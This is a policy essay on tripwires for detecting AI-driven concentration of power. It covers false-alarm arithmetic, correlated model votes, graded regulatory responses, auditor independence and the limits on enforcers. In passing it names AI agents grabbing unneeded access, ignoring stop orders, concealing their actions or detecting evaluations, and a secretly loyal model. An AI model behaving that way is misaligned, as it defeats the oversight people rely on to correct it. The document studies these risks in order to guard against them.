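A model can also gain influence without breaking any rule if many people or organisations let it decide for them. Suppose 100 people vote independently on a proposal, and 20 copies of one model vote alongside them. The copies have 20 of the 120 votes, or 17%. If the copies all vote the same way, whichever side they choose wins outright when 41 to 59 of the people vote yes. If each person is equally likely to vote yes or no, this happens about 94% of the time.

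This result depends heavily on the assumption that people vote by coin toss, as does the Banzhaf index for shareholders. If the number of people voting yes is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100, the copies decide the outcome in only 19 of 101 cases, or about 19%. The bloc is therefore most powerful when people have no strong shared opinion, which may be true of many technical decisions they would be tempted to leave to AI.

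The arithmetic is the same if 20 of the 120 voters are not machines but people who always follow one chatbot's advice.

Copies with different instructions may not always agree. A regulator could give them the same set of decisions and measure the correlation, r, between their votes. A standard formula from survey statistics then estimates how many independent voters n copies are worth:

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

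With a correlation of 0.9, 20 copies are equivalent to only 1.1 independent voters. Models from different suppliers should do better, but perhaps by less than one would hope. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Elliot Kim and colleagues found that on one set of questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Even at a correlation of 0.3, 20 different models would be equivalent to only about three independent voters.

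### Limiting, diversifying and suspending

Weak evidence is enough to justify limiting an agent's permissions, because operators can do it quickly and restore them if the alarm was false. An agent that acquires access it doesn't need, or ignores a legitimate order to stop, could automatically lose its ability to change systems or spend money until somebody has investigated. An agent with a dangerous combination of permissions should lose the same abilities, even if it has done nothing wrong. If a model does a rising share of a developer's research, outside evaluators would have reason to check who approves its work and whether people could still do that work themselves.

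Wide reach calls for a different response, because a popular model may be well behaved. If one model and its close relatives advise a large part of a public body, or cast a large bloc of votes, the law could require that body to use several suppliers. The body should choose them by testing how often their models disagree. Some decisions should also involve a minimum number of people who form their opinions without AI advice.

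Suspending a deployment is much more disruptive, especially if hospitals or benefit offices rely on the model. It should therefore require evidence from real use rather than a single benchmark score, such as repeated incidents in which the model concealed what it did, or a failure of the controls meant to stop it. Regulators should require organisations that depend on the model to have a replacement ready before an emergency. For open-weight models, regulators would have to act before release, because nobody can recall copies that people have already downloaded.

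## How often would the alarm be false, missed or too late, and who should act on it?

A false alarm can do real damage, but missing a danger could be much worse. How often each mistake would happen depends on how well the tripwire works and how rare the danger is.

### Why most alarms would be false

Suppose a regulator monitors 1,000 cases, each a developer, government or AI model in a particular year, and 20 are dangerous. If the tripwire fires in 80% of the dangerous cases and 5% of the harmless ones, it produces 0.8 × 20 = 16 correct alarms and 0.05 × 980 = 49 false ones. About a quarter of the alarms are correct, and the tripwire misses four dangerous cases.

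The general formula is Bayes' rule:

P(danger | alarm) = hb / (hb + f(1 − b))

Here b is the base rate (the fraction of cases that are dangerous), h is the fraction of dangerous cases that set off the tripwire, and f is the fraction of harmless cases that also set it off. If only one case in 1,000 were dangerous, about 1.6% of the same tripwire's alarms would be correct.

Nobody knows the base rate for extreme, AI-driven concentration of power, because it has never happened. A regulator could still estimate the false-alarm rate, f, by running a proposed tripwire on old data about companies and governments that turned out to be harmless.

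### Requiring two indicators to agree

A second indicator can remove most of the false alarms. The table assumes that the second indicator is as good as the first and that their errors are independent.

| Rule | Correct alarms | False alarms | Misses | Share of alarms that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One indicator | 16 | 49 | 4 | 25% |
| Both must fire | 13 | 2–3 | 7 | 84% |
| Either may fire | 19 | 96 | 1 | 17% |

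Real indicators are rarely independent. A developer that raises a lot of money usually buys a lot of computing power, so its capital share and compute share tend to rise together whether or not the developer is dangerous. Two indicators can also share an error, for example if both rely on the same estimate of the world's chips.

If the two indicators' errors have a correlation of r, both fire in a harmless case with probability

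f² + r × f(1 − f)

With r = 0.1, requiring both measures to agree leaves about 7 false alarms instead of 2 or 3. With r = 0.5, it leaves 26 false alarms and 14 correct ones, so just over a third of the alarms are correct. The best pairs therefore combine different kinds of evidence. A compute share estimated from chip sales would pair better with a register of public bodies that can't change supplier than with the developer's market value.

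### Forecasts of coups and backsliding

Political scientists have tried to predict seizures of power for decades, and some publish their error rates. Predictive Heuristics' *How are coups measured?* describes forecasts by Andreas Beger and Michael Ward, who trained a model on data going back to 1960 and tested it on the years 2010 to 2019. Each test case was one country in one year, and coup attempts occurred in 1.2% of them.

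The model did well on one common measure: it gave a case with a coup attempt a higher risk than a case without one 81% of the time. But its area under the precision-recall curve was only 0.047. This is roughly the share of alarms that are correct, averaged over thresholds from strict to loose. It amounts to about 20 false alarms for each correct one, which is still four times better than guessing.

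Forecasts of democratic backsliding do better. V-Dem's *V-Forecast* estimates the risk that a country will drop to a less democratic category within two years, for example from an electoral democracy to an electoral autocracy. It combines three machine-learning models and over 400 variables. In tests on the same decade it scored 0.45 on the second measure, against about 0.04 for guessing. Gradual decline probably leaves more evidence beforehand than a coup that officers plan in secret. V-Dem's task is also easier because it is predicting its own ratings, partly from its own data.

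Even so, more than half of the alarms would be false at that average. The yearly rate of backsliding also varied from 1.4% to 10%. If the invented tripwire above kept the same hit and false-alarm rates, 19% of its alarms would be correct in the year with the least backsliding and 64% in the year with the most.

A warning system can also become less accurate over time. *A Global Model for Forecasting Political Instability* (Goldstone, Bates and colleagues, 2010) reported over 80% accuracy two years ahead, using data from 1955 to 2003. *The Future is a Moving Target* (Bowlsby, Chenoweth and colleagues, 2019) found that the model's performance peaked in 1995–2004, the period the original study used to validate it, and was relatively poor afterwards. The Arab uprisings explained only part of the decline. The causes of instability had changed, and the model became less accurate without anyone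 trying to game it. A tripwire for AI would face faster change and would have to be built without past cases.

The false-alarm rate is especially uncertain because, as the political scientist Joep van Lit points out, studies of democratic backsliding rarely compare countries that became more autocratic with similar ones that didn't. If we study only the countries where democracy declined, we can't tell how often the same warning signs appeared without a decline following.

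The harm from a mistake also depends on what people do about the alarm. Somer and McCoy (2026), in *Alarm or Caution?*, count 25 countries that have had democratic backsliding since 1990, and only four of them returned to their original level of democracy. That is a strong reason to act early. In 2010, Turkish voters had to accept or reject 26 constitutional amendments together. Most were uncontroversial, but a few let the government pack the courts, and many supporters of democracy voted yes because they weighed each amendment separately.

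Venezuela's opposition made the opposite mistake. It tried to remove Hugo Chávez through a coup, a general strike and mass protests in 2002 and 2003, then boycotted the 2005 legislative elections. Somer and McCoy think this confused strategy helped Chávez's party gain complete control of the legislature and the Supreme Court. Chávez was a threat to democracy, so the alarm wasn't false, but the opposition lost its credibility because its response was too extreme for the evidence most Venezuelans had seen.

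### The credit-to-GDP gap

Bank regulation has a warning number with an action attached. The credit-to-GDP gap is the difference between a country's ratio of private debt to GDP and that ratio's long-term trend. A large gap suggests that lending has grown dangerously fast. The international Basel III rules use it as a guide to how much extra capital banks should hold. When the gap is between 2 and 10 percentage points, the guide is

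extra capital = 2.5% × (gap − 2) / 8

as a share of risk-weighted assets. A gap of 6 points therefore suggests a buffer of 1.25%.

*The credit-to-GDP gap and countercyclical capital buffers*, from the Bank for International Settlements, concedes that many criticisms of the gap have merit but calls it a robust single indicator of financial vulnerability across many countries and crises. The trade magazine CFO quotes the Bank as finding that in several cases the gap gave a signal "four, five or even more years before a crisis". A bank can survive holding extra capital for five years, but a developer that had to stop training models five years too soon would probably go out of business.

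A rising ratio can also be harmless. Germany's central bank, the Bundesbank, notes that credit has sometimes grown faster than the economy for sound reasons, such as new financial instruments. Similarly, an AI developer's market share can rise because its models are better.

The main technical criticism is that later data can substantially change the trend, which regulators calculate with a statistical filter that uses only the data available at the time. Galardo (2021) studied 26 countries from 1971 to 2018 and found this problem "serious and pervasive", though fixable. Lof and Jylhä (2019), in *Mind the Basel Gap*, showed that the filtered gap is nearly equivalent to a much simpler measure, the change in the credit ratio over the previous 16 quarters.

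That equivalence matters for AI because a measure of change falls to zero once the change stops. If a country's credit ratio rises from 100% to 120% over four years and then stays there, the four-year change drops from 20 points to zero over the next four years, although people still owe the money. A company that took 40% of the world's compute and held it for four years would also stop setting off this kind of alarm, just as its position became entrenched. A tripwire for power would therefore need one threshold for growth and another for the level of concentration.

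### How long does it take to respond?

The US Justice Department sued Google over its search monopoly in October 2020. Judge Amit Mehta found the company liable in August 2024 and ruled on remedies in September 2025, almost five years after the case began. ChatGPT appeared just over two years into the case, and Mehta cited competition from generative AI when he declined to make Google sell its Chrome browser.

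An AI developer could grow much larger in that time. In Epoch AI's illustration, a leading developer's share of compute grows by a third each year. At that rate, a 10% share at the start of such a case would reach about 40% by the end.

We can turn this around to find how low a threshold has to be. If a regulator wants its action to take effect before an actor's share reaches S, and the whole process takes d years, the threshold must be at most

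S / (4/3)ᵈ

Suppose S is 50%, an arbitrary figure. A process as long as the Google case would need a threshold of about 12%, which by some estimates OpenAI had already passed by the end of 2025. The EU's gatekeeper procedure is faster. Its deadlines for notification, decision and compliance, plus the nine months Epoch AI took to publish its estimates, add up to about 19 months, which would allow a threshold of 32%. A slow response therefore causes false alarms, because the regulator has to set the threshold low enough to include companies that may never become dangerous.

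The developer can also use the delay. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) warns that companies or countries at the frontier could make a temporary lead permanent, for example by filing patents on an unprecedented scale or by shaping regulation while they still have the influence. After five years, the law a regulator was enforcing might have changed.

Governments can act quickly when they skip procedure. Some American agencies cut off Anthropic's models on the day President Trump ordered it, while the two courts that reviewed the government's actions took six and seven months to reach conflicting rulings. A better way to save time would be to write temporary measures into law in advance. A regulator could freeze a developer's acquisitions, or forbid it to cut off public services, for 60 days while a court reviewed the evidence. This would preserve the existing situation before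 anyone had to prove the whole case.

### Matching the response to the evidence

A response makes sense when the probability of danger is greater than C/L, where C is what the response costs whether or not the danger is real, and L is the loss it prevents if the danger is real. An alarm that is right a quarter of the time easily justifies an inspection that costs 1% of the loss it could prevent. Breaking up a company at a cost of half the potential loss would need a probability above 50%. Two agreeing indicators would put the probability above 50% if their errors were independent, but not if the errors had a correlation of 0.5.

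Drastic action meant to prevent permanent tyranny can also contribute to it. For example, halting the wrong developer might put the one that is planning to seize power in the lead. C can therefore be enormous too, so a weak alarm may not justify a drastic response, even though the potential loss from tyranny is so large.

Inspections help because they add evidence before anyone takes drastic action. In the first example, the tripwire flagged 65 cases. If inspectors recognise 90% of the dangerous ones and clear 90% of the harmless ones, about 14 correct and 5 false alarms remain. Nearly three-quarters of the alarms would now be correct, and inspectors would visit 65 cases instead of 1,000.

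A graded scheme could look like this.

| Evidence | Response | Who approves it | When it ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| One indicator crosses its threshold | Disclosure and questions | Regulator's staff | At the next normal reading |
| The crossing lasts, or the answers don't add up | Unannounced inspection | Regulator's board | When inspectors report |
| Two indicators from different sources agree | Freeze on acquisitions, guaranteed access for customers | Board, then a court within weeks | After 60 days unless renewed |
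| An inspection confirms that others can no longer contest the actor's decisions | Suspension, separation or other coercion | Court | At a fixed review date |

The scheme suits companies and models better than states. It also needs a way to skip steps. If inspectors discover a secretly loyal model running military systems, they shouldn't have to wait for a second quarter of compute data.

### Making the measurement harder to game

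Averaging over time stops an actor from looking small on a single date, as the largest banks did at the end of each year. But it also delays the alarm. If an actor's share grows by a third each year, its 12-month average crosses a threshold about six months after the share itself. A regulator could use the latest figure to trigger inspections and the average to trigger penalties, so that the delay affects only the more serious step.

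Unannounced measurement makes temporary concealment risky. If a developer exceeds a limit on 20% of days, an inspector who arrives on a random day has a 20% chance of finding out. Ten such visits raise the chance to 89%. But a company can still cheat if it can recognise the test, as Volkswagen did. Its diesel cars detected laboratory conditions and turned their emission controls fully on. Researchers at West Virginia University found much higher emissions on ordinary roads, and American regulators later put them at up to 40 times the legal limit. Inspectors would need an equivalent of the road test for AI models, because many models already show signs of detecting when they are being evaluated.

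Auditors also need to be independent of the companies they check. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan tested this in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), an experiment with factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. Factories normally chose and paid their own pollution auditors, who reported that 7% of the factories broke the limit on airborne particles. According to independent measurements, 59% did.

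For some of the factories, Duflo and her colleagues assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had others repeat a sample of their measurements. These auditors were 80% less likely to falsely report that a factory complied, and the factories cut their pollution. AI audits could adopt all three changes, although far fewer people can audit a frontier developer than can measure a factory's pollution, and many of those qualified to audit a developer may hope to work for one.

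### Automatic rules or official judgement?

An automatic rule removes the opportunity to lobby officials at the last moment. Karnofsky's account of the pressure to declare that Anthropic's models lacked dangerous capabilities is a good argument for such a rule. American stock exchanges, for example, halt trading for 15 minutes when the S&P 500 falls 7% below the previous day's close, and nobody has to decide whether the fall is justified. This rule halted trading on four days in March 2020.

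In January 2016, China introduced a rule that closed the stock market for the day after a 7% fall. The rule closed the market on two of the first four trading days. The securities regulator suspended it within a week, conceding that it had encouraged investors to sell before the market closed. A published threshold for AI could similarly make a developer hurry to finish a training run, or make plotters act, before the restrictions began.

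Bank regulators in the EU follow a principle of "guided discretion", under which national authorities look at a fixed set of warning indicators when they set the capital buffer but may depart from them (Kalatie, Laakkonen and Tölö, 2015). The Bank of England raised its buffer to 2% in July 2023 even though Britain's credit gap was far below zero. Officials used their judgement to correct what they considered a missed warning. The same freedom would let officials ignore an alarm that was inconvenient for a powerful company.

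For AI, the mild responses, disclosure and inspection, could begin automatically as soon as an indicator crossed its threshold, unless the regulator's board voted to stop them and published its reasons. This would put the burden on officials who want to do nothing, at the stage where a false alarm does little harm. Severe, coercive responses would always require a decision by people who could examine the particular case.

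### The Supreme Court and the independence of regulators

How well discretion works depends on the people who exercise it and their freedom to say no. The FTC, which enforces American competition law alongside the Justice Department, has five commissioners who serve seven-year terms. The law that created it allowed a president to remove them only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. In March 2025 President Trump fired its two Democratic commissioners without giving any of these reasons, telling them that their service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities.

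On 29 June 2026 the U.S. Supreme Court upheld the firings by six votes to three. *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026) holds that the FTC exercises executive power, which the Constitution gives to the president, so the president must be able to remove its commissioners at will. It overrules a 1935 precedent that had protected them. Michigan Public's *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent* (2026) calls the ruling a major expansion of presidential control over bodies "once seen as a check" on the president.

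When the FTC's five commissioners decide independently by majority, each has a voting power index of 1/5. If the president can dismiss anyone who disagrees, his index comes close to 1, limited mainly by the need for Senate confirmation of replacements. The Justice Department, the other antitrust enforcer, already answered to him, so having two enforcers is less of a safeguard if he can overrule both. Law360's *FTC Chair Defends Overlapping Antitrust Authorities* reports that the FTC's chairman still defends having two enforcers, but says his agency is as beholden to the White House as the Justice Department is.

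The majority had a serious argument that an independent agency with wide powers may answer to nobody, because voters can remove a president but not a commissioner. The three dissenting justices replied that Congress had created independent agencies since 1887, and predicted "chaos" as courts worked out which officials the ruling covered. On the same day, the Court kept the protections for governors of the Federal Reserve because of the Fed's "distinct historical tradition", which a new AI regulator would not have.

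Congress could also split an agency's powers among several bodies, or require a quorum or a supermajority for the agency to act, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026). If a five-member AI commission had at most three members from one party and needed four votes to halt a developer, the president's party could not do so alone. But the four-vote rule would also make the commission easier to disable. A president could fire the two members from outside the party and leave their seats empty, and the remaining three could not halt a developer.

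### Who restrains the enforcer?

A body that can halt AI developers would have extraordinary power. It could protect a favoured company by stopping its rivals, or use threats to make developers serve the government's political aims. Even an honest mistake could increase concentration. If four developers each have a quarter of a market and the regulator wrongly stops one, the other three have a third each, and the HHI rises from 2,500 to 3,333.

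One reply is that the power to stop something is narrower than the power to direct it. A regulator that can only halt a training run doesn't get the model or decide how anyone uses it. This is reassuring if the same limits apply to every developer, but much less so if the regulator can choose whom to stop, because it could then pick the winner by stopping every other developer.

Another reply is that governments already have broad powers over AI companies, as the Pentagon's threats against Anthropic showed. A law with published thresholds, deadlines and judicial review might restrain officials more than the current arrangement does. But it would have to replace the vaguer emergency powers, or officials could use whichever powers had fewer checks.

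The most practical reply is to divide the job, so that one body measures, another decides, and a court reviews the decision. If each has a 10% chance of approving an abusive order and they judge independently, all three approve it 0.1% of the time. If one person controls all three, the chance rises to 10%. As with correlated indicators, the benefit depends on independence, which is why the Court's ruling matters so much here. An American scheme would need at least one participant whom the president can't fire, such as a federal judge or a state's attorney general. Dividing the job also produces misses, because if each body independently rejects 10% of justified orders, only 73% get through.

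Sienicki and Sienicki argue that neither concentrated nor widely dispersed access to AI is automatically safe, and that anyone who predicts catastrophe from concentration has to explain why the available ways of correcting it would fail. A regulator should also be open to correction. Developers should be able to appeal quickly, outsiders should be able to recalculate the figures that set off the alarm, and the regulator's powers should expire unless the legislature renews them. With those protections, there is a strong case for letting the regulator demand information and carry out inspections. The power to shut a developer down is harder to justify where the government also buys that developer's models and wants to use them without restrictions.
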